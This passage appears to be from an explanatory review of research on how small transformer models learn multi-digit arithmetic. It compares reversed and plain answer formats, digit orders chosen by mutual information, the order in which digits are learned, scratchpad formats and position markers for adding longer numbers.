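Matrix completion can't explain why reversal helps, though, because the table is the same whichever way the answers are written. The explanation also doesn't extend to longer numbers. With three digits, the table has 1,000 rows. The reversed model made its jump at around 2,500 examples, and that many random examples would leave about 80 rows empty. No completion algorithm can fill an empty row, because nothing is known about the number it stands for. With ten digits, the table would have ten billion rows and at most 500,000 examples, so almost every row would be empty.

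Lee and colleagues tested empty rows by removing from the training data every sum that contained any of 100, 200 or 500 randomly chosen numbers. With 500 numbers missing, about half of those below 1,000, the plain model got 94.4% of the sums involving them right, and the reversed model got 100%. Neither did worse than a model trained on all the numbers. The network processes a number digit by digit, so it can handle 507 without having been trained on it if it has been trained on other numbers with the same digits in the same places.

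The next test was harder because the training data left out one digit in one place. For example, the training sums might have no 5 in the ones place but plenty in the tens and hundreds. The table gives average accuracy on sums that do have a 5 in the place where the training data had none.

| Place without a 5 in training | Plain | Plain, nothing removed | Reversed | Reversed, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
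| Ones | 81.8% | 92.6% | 90.3% | 99.9% |
| Tens | 83.9% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 100.0% |
| Hundreds | 85.9% | 95.2% | 94.5% | 100.0% |

A network that used one rule for every column would lose no accuracy in this test, while one with a separate rule for each column would do very badly, because it would not have learned what a 5 means in the place where training left it out. The results are closer to the first case, but they varied by several points between runs. In the first version of the paper, the reversed model scored only 66% when 5s were left out of the ones place, below the plain model's 76.7%.

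Leaving all numbers of one length out of training reduced accuracy much more. A reversed model trained only on one-digit and three-digit numbers could not add two-digit numbers. So the model could generalize to new digits, but only in numbers of the lengths it was trained on.

The size of the local rule may predict the jump better than the size of the table does. For each column, the rule has at most 200 cases, since there are 100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry. In 1,000 random three-digit sums, each case comes up about five times per column. That figure doesn't fall as the numbers get longer, which would fit with the reversed format needing about the same number of examples at each length. The count is rough, and the tests with missing digits show that the network can get many cases right in a column where it never saw them.

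### Is full reversal the best order?

A four-digit answer has 24 possible digit orders, including plain and reversed. In *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried every order on six small arithmetic tasks. They trained a six-layer GPT from scratch on 90% of all possible examples and tested it on the rest. The operands and answers had fixed lengths, and the text had no delimiters or mathematical signs in any order. This isolates the effect of digit order better than the comparison between plain sums and reversed sums with dollar signs.

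The table shows the average accuracy over three runs. The digits of the answer are numbered from the left, so 4321 means a four-digit answer is fully reversed. The last task is to find how many chickens and rabbits have a given number of heads and legs. The answer has two digits for the chickens followed by two for the rabbits.

| Task | Plain | Reversed | Mutual-information order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
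| Three-digit addition | 85.09% | 99.99% | 97.46% | 99.99% (4321) |
| Two-digit multiplication | 70.15% | 95.35% | 97.38% | 98.22% (3241) |
| Three-digit multiplication | 71.43% | 88.15% | 96.23% | 99.66% (543621) |
| Logarithm of a four-digit number | 95.99% | 96.63% | 96.63% | 98.21% (1432) |
| Greatest common divisor | 91.45% | 92.59% | 92.59% | 95.80% (132) |
| Chickens and rabbits | 34.92% | 45.04% | 89.48% | 92.12% (4231) |

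For addition, full reversal ranked first out of 24 orders and the plain format ranked 18th. Yang and colleagues measured every order after the same number of training steps, which they set by when the best order levelled off. The plain score is close to the 85% in the NanoGPT experiment, but it shows how far behind the plain model was at that point, and the model might have improved with more training.

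Other orders beat full reversal on the remaining five tasks. Some of these results may be partly luck, since the highest of 24 scores will usually be somewhat too high, and the stopping point also favours the top-scoring order. The chicken and rabbit result is especially uncertain because if heads and legs can each have at most two digits, only 650 of these puzzles have a solution, which would leave about 65 for testing. The three-digit multiplication result is harder to attribute to luck, because the test set had about 100,000 problems and the best of the 720 orders beat reversal by more than 11 points.

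This is consistent with the search by Sato and colleagues, which selected the reversed order for some longer products. The search compared orders only by their early loss, so it could have missed a better one, and where reversal already scored 100%, no other order could score higher.

Carries alone can't explain all the results. In the chicken and rabbit task, full reversal writes both digits of the number of rabbits and then both digits of the number of chickens, lowest digit first in each. The best order also writes each number lowest digit first, but alternates between the two numbers. Both orders treat carries in the same way, but full reversal scored 45% and the best order scored 92%, which is a large difference even allowing for the small test set.

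Yang and colleagues also wanted a way to choose an order without training a model on each one. Their rule starts with the answer digit that has the highest mutual information with the operands, adds that digit to the known information, and repeats the process for the digits that remain. The mutual information between the known information $S$ and a digit $t$ is

$$I(S;t) = H(t) - H(t \mid S),$$

where $H(t)$ measures the uncertainty about the digit beforehand and $H(t \mid S)$ the uncertainty that is left once $S$ is known.

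In these tasks the operands completely determine the answer, so the second term is zero and $I(S;t)$ is just $H(t)$. The rule therefore puts the most evenly distributed digits first, and adding the chosen digits to $S$ makes no difference. In three-digit addition, the ones, tens and hundreds digits are all equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the rule ranks them equally and only places the leading digit, which is always 0 or 1, last. This probably explains why it ranked fifth for addition and missed full reversal.

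The rule gives a more definite answer for multiplication. The ones digit of a product is 0 in 27% of cases, so it is less evenly distributed than the tens and hundreds digits, and the rule puts it after them. The best order for two-digit multiplication also puts the ones digit after those two. Across the six tasks, the rule averaged 94.96%, compared with 86.29% for full reversal and 74.84% for the plain format.

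The rule doesn't account for how hard a digit is to compute, so it's not obvious why it works as well as it does. An evenly distributed digit may give the model more information once it is in the text. A model can also learn the digits in a different order from the one it writes them in. *Shattered Compositionality* found that models adding four numbers learned the highest digit first even when they had to write it second or third.

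## Do models learn the digits in the order they write them?

Lee and colleagues proposed the reversed format partly because it follows the order in which pupils learn to add, from the ones column up. They were describing how a trained model could work. Whether a model also learns the lowest digit first is a separate question, which researchers can test by tracking the error on each answer digit during training. In most of these experiments, the highest digit improved first, even when the model had to write it last.

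### Sums of four numbers

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao and colleagues trained 10.6-million-parameter NanoGPT models, like that of Lee and colleagues, to add four numbers, as in 349+102+382+907=1740. They used one million training sums and drew each number at random from 0 to 999. At regular intervals during training, they tested the models on sums and counted how often each digit of the answer was wrong.

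In the plain format, the model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the ones. It learned them in the same order in the reversed format, which puts the ones digit first, and in two scrambled formats (hundreds, thousands, ones, tens; and tens, ones, thousands, hundreds).

The plain model also learned faster. It learned the tens digit after about 25,000 training steps and the ones digit after about 40,000, or roughly 20 passes through the training set. Between 60,000 and 64,000 steps, the reversed model's answers were still scattered around the correct sum, though mostly within 20 of it. The researchers repeated the reversed experiment with two other random seeds and found the same learning order, but they give no error bars, so the size of the speed difference is uncertain.

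The reversed model's mistakes also suggest that it was estimating the size of the sum and gradually improving the estimate, even though it had to write the ones digit first. Between 1,000 and 1,800 steps, its answers could be several hundred too high or too low. By about 10,000 steps, most were within 100 of the correct sum. At each stage the errors roughly followed a bell curve, which narrowed as training continued. This seemed different from the mistakes of a pupil who forgets a carry, which are usually off by exactly 10 or 100.

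The models learned the digits in the same order when Zhao and colleagues reversed the operands, always took the most probable digit instead of sampling, or trained larger networks with 20 and 100 million parameters. Writing out the steps made training much shorter, but the models still didn't learn the ones digit first. With rotary or relative position encodings, the reversed model learned the thousands, hundreds and tens in that order, but had still not learned the ones digit after two million training steps. Only one variant partly changed the order. It let all the tokens written so far attend to each other in both directions. The higher digits still improved first, but the ones digit later overtook the tens.

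### Why the highest digit is easier to start with

Zhao and colleagues explain the learning order by how much information a single operand digit provides about each digit of the answer. For example, the sum of two one-digit numbers can be written with two digits, from 00 to 18. If the first number is 9, the tens digit is 1 in nine cases out of ten, and if the first number is 0, the tens digit is never 1. On average, knowing only the first number provides 0.28 bits of information about the tens digit.

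The first number alone provides no information about the ones digit of the sum. Whatever the first number is, the second number can make the ones digit any of the ten digits, all equally likely. But if the model also knows whether the sum carried, the first number provides an average of 0.42 bits about the ones digit. For example, if the first number is 9 and there is no carry, the second number must be 0, so the ones digit is 9, but if the first number is 0 and there is no carry, the ones digit could still be anything.

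Their theorem extends this to four three-digit numbers. Let $a_1,a_2,a_3$ be the digits of one operand and $e_0,e_1,e_2,e_3$ those of the answer, both starting with the highest, and let $k_i$ be the carry that leaves the column containing $a_i$. If all the numbers are uniformly random, then

$$I(a_1;e_0)>0, \qquad I(a_i;e_j)=0 \ \text{ for } j\ge 1, \qquad I(a_i;e_i\mid k_i)>0.$$

The last expression contains the carry out of the column, while the school method needs the carry into it. A model that follows these clues would therefore work from the highest digit down. It would start with a rough estimate of the total and use it to infer something about the carries, which would make the lower operand digits informative.

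To check this, the researchers calculated the same quantities from the model's predictions during training. Each quantity rose to its value in the data at about the time the loss dropped and the corresponding digit became accurate. But this is weak evidence for the explanation, because any model that predicts a digit correctly will match the data's statistics for that digit, however it learned to predict it.

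The theorem shows that a model that combines only some of the operands' four ones digits predicts the ones digit of the answer no better than guessing. This probably leaves training with little partial progress to build on. The theorem also doesn't show that the ones digit is hard to compute, since the four digits together determine it completely.

### Taking away the highest digit

If a model uses what it learns from the highest digit to learn the lower ones, the lower digits should be harder to learn without it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. In both the plain and the reversed format, the model failed to learn any of the lower digits, with error close to that of random guessing.

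A random hundreds digit had a milder effect, which depended on the format. The plain model still learned the tens and ones digits, but took about 125,000 and 200,000 steps respectively, five times as long as usual. The reversed model never learned the ones digit and still got the tens digit wrong in more than 20% of cases. The reversed model learned all the other digits when the tens digit was random, and it learned the higher digits without difficulty when the ones digit was random.

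Random digits could also disrupt training by adding noise. To rule this out, the researchers kept the correct answers but removed the thousands digit from the loss, so the model wasn't trained to predict it. They used the reversed format, where the thousands digit comes last. The model only had to learn to write the ones, tens and hundreds, in the same order as the school method, which doesn't need the thousands digit to compute them. After 800,000 steps, it still got each of the three digits wrong about 90% of the time, the same as random guessing.

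This is the strongest evidence that the learning order matters. In this setting, the model learned the ones digit only if it was also learning the thousands digit, although the ones digit doesn't mathematically depend on it. The most likely reason is that predicting the thousands digit forces the network to estimate the size of the sum, which it then reuses for the lower digits. However, the result covers only one type of task and one training setup, and other networks might learn the ones digit directly.

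In the experiment with random ones digits, the model still learned the tens digit easily. This is a problem for the usual explanation of why reversal helps, which is that the model can work out the carry into the tens column from the ones digit it has just written. A random ones digit gives no information about the carry, so the model had to get the carry from the operands instead.

### Sums of two numbers

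Most studies of addition use two numbers, which makes the ones digit much easier because it depends on only two operand digits, with 100 possible combinations instead of 10,000. Even so, the models that Zhao and colleagues trained on two-number sums also learned the digits from highest to lowest in both formats.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found the same starting point in a much smaller model, with one layer and one attention head. The model was trained to add two numbers of up to four digits and write the answer in reverse. The loss stayed almost flat, then fell abruptly. During the flat period, the model already predicted the last digit it had to write, the 0 or 1 that shows whether the sum carried into a fifth column. It got most of the other digits wrong and tended to repeat the same digit.

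A model can predict this final carry fairly well from just two of the eight operand digits. If the digits are uniformly random, the two in the highest column determine the carry 90% of the time, and guessing in the remaining cases gives about 95% accuracy overall.

The evidence from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, is harder to interpret. They trained a six-layer model on 100,000 reversed sums in which at least one number had four digits, then repeated the experiment with five digits. Early in training, the model's outputs for the two highest places followed the correct values more closely than those for the lower places. Elsewhere, however, they write that the model learns these two places last. That statement comes from a discussion of shorter numbers, for which the model has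 to learn that the top places are empty, so both could be true, but Xu and colleagues do not reconcile them.

Two studies of five-digit addition in the plain format disagree more clearly. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez found that a one-layer model learned the leading 0 or 1 much faster than any other digit. Part of this advantage comes from the digit having only two possible values. A model that has learned only this has a loss of about 0.69, compared with 2.30 for a digit that could be any of ten. By the end of training, the loss was lowest on the first two digits, almost as low on the ones digit, and highest on the tens. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in multiplication, where their model learned the digits from both ends towards the middle.

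Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a very similar one-layer model, but found that the loss fell fastest on the ones digit. They attribute this to the ones digit needing no carry, and compare it to how people learn simple tasks before complex ones.

The training data may explain some of the difference, because Quirke and Barez included extra sums with long carry chains. The two studies may also describe different parts of similar learning curves. Quirke and Barez note that once their model learned to compute the ones digit, its loss on that digit quickly became very low and steady. Predictions of the highest digit can improve early, because a rough estimate of the sum is usually enough to get it right. They can still take longer to become fully reliable, because in a few sums the highest digit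 depends on carries from much lower digits.

| Experiment | Numbers added | Answer order | Digit learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shattered Compositionality* | Four, up to 999 | Plain, reversed and two scrambled orders | Highest |
| *Shattered Compositionality* | Two | Plain and reversed | Highest |
| Gopalani and Hu | Two, up to four digits | Reversed | Highest |
| Xu and colleagues | Two, up to four or five digits | Reversed | Highest two, by one of two accounts |
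| *Understanding Addition in Transformers* | Two, five digits | Plain | Highest |
| Qiu and colleagues | Two, five digits | Plain | Lowest |

Only one model learned the lowest digit first, and it had to write that digit last. None of these experiments supports the idea that reversing the answer makes a model learn from the ones column up.

The one-layer models did resemble pupils in learning to add a column before learning to carry into it, but they did this separately for each column. Quirke and Barez split the loss on each digit by what the sum required. For the middle digits, the loss fell on sums without a carry before it fell on sums with one, and it stayed erratic when a carry had to pass through a column that summed to 9. Qiu and colleagues found the same sequence.

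### Why the two speed comparisons disagree

Lee and colleagues found that reversed models needed far fewer different sums to learn from, while Zhao and colleagues found that plain models needed fewer training steps on a fixed set of a million sums. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a format could need fewer examples but more steps. The experiments also differed in several other ways.

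| | Lee and colleagues | *Shattered Compositionality* |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each sum | Two | Four |
| Largest possible carry | 1 | 3 |
| Different training sums | Up to 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Choice of sums | Balanced by length and number of carries | Random |
| Boundaries between sums | Continuous text, with dollar signs only in the reversed format | One sum per sequence |

The boundaries gave the reversed format an advantage only in the first experiment. But they can't explain the whole disagreement, because reversal still helped with two-number sums when both formats had dollar signs and when neither did. Zhao and colleagues found the same learning order with continuous text cut into random windows, but they don't discuss how this affected the difference in speed.

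Balancing the data probably matters less, since it barely changed overall accuracy in the one test Lee and colleagues ran. None of the studies here varied the number of training examples for four-number sums.

The most plausible cause is the number of operands. With two numbers, the rule for one column has at most 200 cases. With four, it has 40,000, because there are 10,000 combinations of digits and four possible carries. A million four-number sums therefore cover each case about 25 times per column on average, compared with 50 times for 10,000 two-number sums. Carries are also more common with four numbers, since four random digits add up to 10 or more 93% of the time, compared with 45% for two.

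The theorem suggests why a plain model might handle this better. It writes the tens digit before the ones digit, so it can compare that tens digit with the operands' tens digits to work out the carry from the ones column. That carry makes the operands' ones digits informative. A reversed model has to write the ones digit without this clue. With only two numbers, the ones digit may be easy enough to learn directly that the clue matters less, and the simpler rule for reversed answers could then matter more. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it directly. Zhao and colleagues trained models on two-number sums in both formats, but they discuss only the learning order in those runs.

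### Learning order and the finished procedure

The learning curves mainly show how a model adds during training. A model that learns the highest digit first may change its procedure as it improves, and could still end up adding from the lowest column. While a reversed model gets the tens digit right but the ones digit wrong, it must be working out the carry from the operands rather than from the ones digit it wrote. The models with rotary and relative position encodings remained at this stage, at least for the two million steps of training.

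Once the model reliably gets the ones digit right, it can start using that digit to find the carry. Gopalani and Hu's trained model is at least consistent with this. When writing each answer digit, it attended mainly to the matching operand digits and less to the digits before them. This looks more like column-by-column addition than an estimate of the whole sum, although the model had learned the final carry first. However, attention patterns show only where a model gets information, not what it does with it.

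As another test of the finished procedure, Zhao and colleagues gave difficult sums to reversed models that had already reached more than 97% accuracy. The two-number model solved 99.99% of sums in which every column carried, and 98.0% of sums whose answers were within 2 of a multiple of 1,000. The second group includes sums with long carry chains, such as 445+555. A rule that looked only one column down would get most sums of this kind wrong, so the model must have been able to follow longer chains. It could have read each carry from the digit it had just written or looked ahead through the operands, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. The four-number model solved about 95% of the sums in each group.

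## What do written intermediate steps add?

With reversed answers, a model still has to recover each carry, either from the digit it has just written or from the operands. A scratchpad puts the carry into the text. When Lee and colleagues trained small models on three-digit sums, the models reached perfect accuracy with about 2,000 examples using a short scratchpad, or about 1,000 using a more detailed one. Reversal alone took more than twice as many examples as the short scratchpad. But the steps make each example much longer, and a model that writes them doesn't necessarily rely on them.

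### The two scratchpads for 128+367

The short scratchpad gives one answer digit (A) and one carry (C) for each column, starting with the lowest.

| Text | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|
| `A->5 , C->1` | Find the last digits, 8 and 7, add them and split the result |
| `A->9 , C->0` | Find 2 and 6, and add them to the carry on the line above |
| `A->4 , C->0` | Find 1 and 3, and do the same |
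| `495` | Copy the three digits in the opposite order, with a 1 in front if the last carry is 1 |

The final answer is still written highest digit first, but this no longer requires lookahead because all the digits are already in the text. The arithmetic on each line is easy. Finding the right digits may be harder, especially when the operands differ in length. In 285+43, for example, the model has to detect on the third line that 43 has no digits left.

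The detailed scratchpad makes the digits to add easier to find. It copies the operands as lists and removes the last digit of each list after every column, so the next two digits are always at the ends of the lists.

| Text | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|
| `[1,2,8] has 3 digits.` | Copy the first operand and count its digits |
| `[3,6,7] has 3 digits.` | The same for the second operand |
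| `[1,2,8] + [3,6,7] , A=[] , C=0 , 8+7+0=15 , A->5 , C->1` | Copy both lists, add their last digits and the carry, and split 15 into 5 and 1 |
| `[1,2] + [3,6] , A=[5] , C=1 , 2+6+1=9 , A->9 , C->0` | Copy the lists without their last digits, copy the result so far and the carry, and add again |
| `[1] + [3] , A=[9,5] , C=0 , 1+3+0=4 , A->4 , C->0` | The same, with 9 now in front of 5 |
| `[] + [] , A=[4,9,5] , C=0 , END` | Notice that both lists are empty, and stop |
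| `4 9 5` | Copy the result, with a 1 in front if the carry is 1 |

Writing the intermediate steps is mostly copying. The only arithmetic is the one-column sum, such as 8+7+0. This sum has the same form in every column, so each example trains the model on the same small addition table three times.

### Fewer examples, more tokens

In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the scratchpads needed fewer training examples than the other formats, but reversal needed the fewest training tokens. The last column below shows the number of examples multiplied by their average length.

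| Format | Tokens per example | Tokens the model must generate | Examples needed | Tokens in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 15 | 6 | Over 4,000 | Over 60,000 |
| Short scratchpad | 64 | 41 | 2,000 | 128,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 281 | 258 | 1,000 | 281,000 |

The reversed format would need more than 8,500 examples to use as many tokens as the short scratchpad. The difference is even larger after training, when a model with the detailed scratchpad needs 43 times as many forward passes per answer as one with reversed answers.

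The scratchpad models also trained for longer, with 50,000 weight updates compared with 5,000 for the plain and reversed models, and processed about 2.5 times as many tokens in total. This may have contributed to their success with few examples, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a reversed model with 2,000 examples already trained on each about 11,000 times.

Models trained with either scratchpad, like those trained on reversed answers, needed roughly the same number of examples whether the sums had up to 5, 7 or 10 digits. When models that could add three-digit numbers were trained further on four-digit sums alone, the one using the detailed scratchpad learned the new length and remained good at the shorter ones, apart from a slight early drop on three-digit sums, while the plain model forgot all the shorter lengths. As in the comparison with reversed answers, differences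 in learning rate may partly explain this difference.

### Scratchpads for sums of four numbers

Scratchpads can also save tokens. *Shattered Compositionality* tested two of them on sums of four numbers. The shorter one regroups the digits by column and then gives the answer:

`349+102+382+907=100(3+1+3+9)+10(4+0+8+0)+1(9+2+2+7)=1740`

The longer one inserts the column totals, `100(16)+10(12)+1(20)`, before the answer. Without a scratchpad, the model needed about 60,000 training iterations. Regrouping reduced this to 10,000, and adding the totals reduced it to 1,000. (The error curves for the plain format suggest a baseline closer to 40,000, which would make the savings somewhat smaller.)

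Counting one token per character, an example has 20 tokens without a scratchpad, 56 with regrouping and 77 with the totals as well. With the 60,000 baseline, regrouping halves the number of tokens the model processes in training, and adding the totals reduces it about fifteenfold. This is consistent with the result for two-number sums, because this study measured training steps while the other measured examples. Four-number sums also give a scratchpad more to simplify.

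The regrouping result is surprising because regrouping involves no arithmetic. It only copies the twelve digits into a new order that puts the digits of each column side by side. If that makes training several times shorter, much of the difficulty without a scratchpad may come from having to bring together the digits of each column.

Neither scratchpad made the model learn the lowest digit first. With regrouping, it learned the digits from highest to lowest. With the totals, it learned the thousands digit first and the other three at almost the same time. However, both scratchpads list the hundreds column first, and neither includes the carries. To get from 16, 12 and 20 to 1740, the model has to carry one from the tens total to the 16 before it writes the second digit. These runs therefore don't show what would happen with steps that start from the ones column. Zhao and colleagues suggest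 closer supervision of column sums and carries as future work.

### What makes a good step?

An intermediate step doesn't help much if it is as hard as the original problem. Lee and colleagues showed this with two detailed scratchpads for subtraction. In one, the model subtracts column by column and corrects a negative result at the end. In the other, it first compares the operands and swaps them if the second is larger. The table shows the main steps for 128−367.

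| Stage | Correct at the end | Compare first |
|---|---|---|
| Before subtracting | None | `128<367 : 128-367=-(367-128)` |
| Ones | `8-7-0=1` | `7-8-0+10=9` |
| Tens | `2-6-0+10=6` | `6-2-1=3` |
| Hundreds | `1-3-1=-3` | `3-1-0=2` |
| Final step | `-300+61=-239` | Add the minus sign |

The models did considerably worse when they compared the operands first, though people would probably find that order more natural. Most of their errors came from choosing the wrong operand as the larger one. After that, they usually carried out the column steps correctly, but on the wrong problem.

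The other scratchpad also shows which operand is larger, but the result emerges gradually. Each column passes a borrow to the next, and the sign of the highest column indicates the larger operand. The model that compares first has to identify the larger operand in one forward pass, before it has written any of the subtraction. A model that writes a plain answer has the same difficulty with the minus sign. The correction at the end is easier than it looks because it always subtracts from a round number. In 300−61, for example, the first digit drops by one, as it would if 61 were replaced by any other two digits except 00.

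Small transformers can learn to compare numbers. *Shattered Compositionality* trained one on 45,000 pairs of four-digit numbers, many chosen to share their first digits. In Lee and colleagues' subtraction scratchpad, the comparison was a single token out of well over 200, so it contributed very little to the loss. Random operands also rarely share their first digits. Either could explain why the models didn't learn the comparison well, but Lee and colleagues tested neither.

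Scratchpads helped much less with sines and square roots, where the steps involve difficult calculations, than with addition and subtraction. The sine scratchpad adds up terms of a series with powers up to the ninth, and the square root scratchpad divides by a four-decimal number at each step.

Division accuracy also depends on step size. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, switched from steps in which the model guesses large parts of the quotient to ordinary long division, which finds one digit at a time. For 3024/6, the model divides 30 by 6, brings down the 2, then brings down the 4. Accuracy rose from 4% to 86.7%. The curriculum also changed, with addition and subtraction taught first, then multiplication, then division, so the new steps may not account for the whole gain. The 4% baseline is also at the low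 end of results for the old steps. On a small test of 25 division problems, models with the old steps scored between 4% and 20% after 100,000 training steps, while models with long division scored 56% and 60% after 30,000.

Kasliwal had no such success with multiplication. The model got the single-digit products right and added the correct number of zeros, but failed when it had to sum as many as nine of these products on one line. Writing out the other steps therefore helped little, and the model solved none of the multiplication problems on the small test.

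### Does the model use the steps?

A model could write correct steps and still work out the answer separately. To test whether the content of the steps matters, Lee and colleagues trained models on short scratchpads with random carries, random digits or both, but with correct final answers. In one example with both randomized, the digits for 686+886 are 8, 1 and 2 instead of 2, 7 and 5, but the answer below them is still 1572. These models needed more training examples than models trained on correct steps, but they eventually reached full accuracy.

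This isn't surprising when only the carries are random, because the digits are still correct and the model can copy nearly the whole answer from them. When only the digits are random, the model can use the correct carries. The important case is when both are random. The model then has to compute the sum from the operands and write it with the highest digit first, which plain models without a scratchpad never learned to do perfectly.

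The models with random steps may have done better than plain ones for several reasons. They had the longer training schedule, and their text had labels before each sum and its answer, which may have helped in the same way as dollar signs. The random steps may also have given the network more positions at which to compute. Their tokens contain no information about the sum, but the network could work out carries in its activations there and use them later. Lee and colleagues don't report a control with the same labels and training schedule but no steps, which would help separate these explanations.

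The experiment shows that a model can learn to add without correct steps, but not that a model trained on correct steps ignores them. Correct carries, unlike random ones, help predict the sum, so a model might well rely on them. The slower learning with random steps suggests that correct steps are useful, although random steps could also slow learning by adding tokens that the model cannot predict.

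In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and Palod (2025) found something similar outside arithmetic. They trained transformers from scratch on solutions accompanied by a formal solver's steps. Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem performed about as well as those trained on correct steps, and generalized better to unfamiliar problems. Even the models trained on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution.

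A more direct test is to change a step after training and see what the model writes next. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) did this with models that track a state through a sequence of inputs and write down each new state. A false state made almost no difference unless it was the most recent one, in which case accuracy on the next state fell to 1.7%. Training on examples with this kind of error raised that accuracy to 89.6%, possibly because the model learned to retrieve the correct state from its own activations.

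Carries in addition have the same structure, because each one depends on the current column and the carry before it. A model trained on correct carries therefore probably reads them from the text, while one trained on unreliable carries probably learns to add without using them. If so, the random-step results are compatible with scratchpads normally working as intended.

An error by one of the detailed-scratchpad models supports this. Lee and colleagues gave 8465+3541 to a model trained only on sums of up to three digits. It copied the operands as 846 and 351, added those correctly column by column, and answered 1197. The answer followed from the numbers in the scratchpad rather than those in the question. This is only one example, though, and the model could have misread the operands the same way without writing anything down.

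Lee and colleagues took models trained on three-digit sums in one format and trained them on four-digit sums in another. Models from the detailed scratchpad had particular trouble, though they should have adapted easily if they had learned to add internally. The researchers think these models first had to unlearn the habit of writing long steps, which could hide an internal ability to add.

### Steps that start with the highest digit

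The addition scratchpads of Lee and colleagues write out the steps and start with the lowest digit, so either feature could explain their success. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, 2026) also uses written steps, but starts with the highest digit. Its steps are based on GASING, an Indonesian method of teaching arithmetic in which pupils work in that order and correct earlier digits when a carry arises.

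For 128+367, the method first gets 4 in the hundreds column, then 8 in the tens. The ones column gives 15, so the carry changes the 8 to 9 and the last digit is 5, making 495. A carry can also change more than one earlier digit. In 445+555, the first two columns each give 9. The ones column gives 10, and its carry raises the second 9 to 10, which then carries into the first 9 and raises it to 10, so the result is 1000.

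A scratchpad can avoid lookahead even when the highest digit comes first, because later steps can correct earlier digits. A plain answer in that order needs lookahead because the model can't change a digit after writing it. With a scratchpad, the model only has to copy the final version of each digit into its answer, though it may have to write the same digit more than once along the way.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir trained an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 90,000 problems, divided equally among addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The questions and intermediate steps were in Indonesian, and the numbers had up to three digits and could appear as numerals or words. On 10,000 new problems, the model got more than 80% right overall. It learned addition and subtraction first, then multiplication and finally division.

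They also tested whether the model used its steps. At several points in training, they blocked its attention from one step to an earlier step whose result it needed, and compared this with blocking an unrelated step. Blocking the needed step increased the loss more, even before the model could solve many problems. By then it already followed the right procedure but made mistakes in the small calculations, such as adding two digits. As these mistakes became rarer, accuracy rose from below 10% to about 60%.

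This is better evidence that a model uses its steps than correct answers alone, because the intervention disrupts the flow of information between the steps. Lumbantobing and Situngkir also used probes to read the results of the small calculations just before the model wrote them. The probes became more accurate during training, mainly in the final layers, which they compare to pupils learning to do sums in their heads. But any model that is about to write the correct digit should contain that digit in its final layers, so the probes add little evidence beyond the falling error rate.

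The study shows that a small model can learn explicit steps that start with the highest digit. Kasliwal's addition steps also start there, splitting 482+357 into 700+130+9 before giving 839. After 100,000 training steps, models using this method solved all 25 addition problems in the small test, though they had first trained on Wikipedia text.

It remains unclear whether direction matters once the steps are written out. Lumbantobing and Situngkir don't report a matching model with steps from the lowest digit up, or one without steps. Their overall accuracy can't replace those comparisons, because it averages four operations, including division, which people normally do from the highest digit down.

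## How do position markers help models add longer numbers?

To write the next digit of a sum, a model has to find the right two digits in the operands and add them, along with any carry. With reversed answers, longer numbers don't make the adding harder, because each column still has the same 200 possible cases. But longer numbers put digits in positions the model didn't have to use in training, and most errors come from failing to find the right digits. Position markers help because the model can match symbols instead of counting places.

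### Losing track of the digits

Lee and colleagues' models rarely got sums right beyond the trained lengths, and one trained only on one-digit and three-digit numbers failed even on two-digit ones. Carries can't explain this, since a two-digit sum has no more carries than a three-digit sum. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues describe a similar result by Jelassi and colleagues, who gave a different type of transformer a few examples of longer sums. The model then added long numbers well, but not numbers of the intermediate lengths missing from training.

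Reversing the answer doesn't by itself enable models to add longer numbers. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained only on reversed addition did poorly on numbers longer than those in training, although they generalized further when also trained on a related task with longer inputs. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports much the same for Mamba, a type of network that isn't a transformer. After training on five-digit numbers, it added numbers of that length perfectly in both the plain and reversed formats, but showed little or no ability to add longer ones in either.

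Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models without markers on numbers of up to ten digits and tested them on eleven-digit numbers. The models often summed digits next to the ones they should have. The researchers then put the two digits of each column together, so that 128+367 became `87,26,13=594`. This didn't help, because the errors moved to neighbouring places in the answer.

Shen and colleagues found a related problem in models that wrote out the sum of each column before the answer. After training on numbers with two to ten digits, these models scored 100% on ten-digit numbers and 0% on eleven-digit ones. On longer numbers, the models left out some of the digits and stopped after ten steps.

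The clearest evidence comes from parity, an easier task in which the model must say whether a row of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. In *Your Context Is Not an Array*, Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024) fine-tuned language models on rows of 10 to 20 bits to write the running parity after each bit. Each step needs only the current bit and the previous parity. They then gave a model 40 bits and measured how strongly each input token influenced each output. The correct bit stood out for the first 20 outputs, but after that the pattern was scrambled. When they changed the text so that each bit came directly before its parity, the models made no mistakes on rows of up to 60 bits. The calculation was the same in both formats, so the models must have failed in the first format because they couldn't find the correct bit.

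### Searching for a symbol instead of counting

With markers, 42+39=81 becomes `a4b2+a3b9=a8b1`, or `a4b2+a3b9=b1a8` if the answer is reversed. The model needs two forward passes for each column. In the first, it writes the marker, which is easy because the markers have a fixed order. In the reversed answer, for example, `a` always follows `b` and its digit. In the second, it finds the same marker in both operands and reads the digits that follow. For `b` these are 2 and 9, so it writes 1. For `a` they are 4 and 3, which give 8 with the carry.

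Transformers learn this kind of search readily. Even simple language models contain induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. The markers also indicate when to stop, because a reversed answer is complete once it reaches the operands' first marker.

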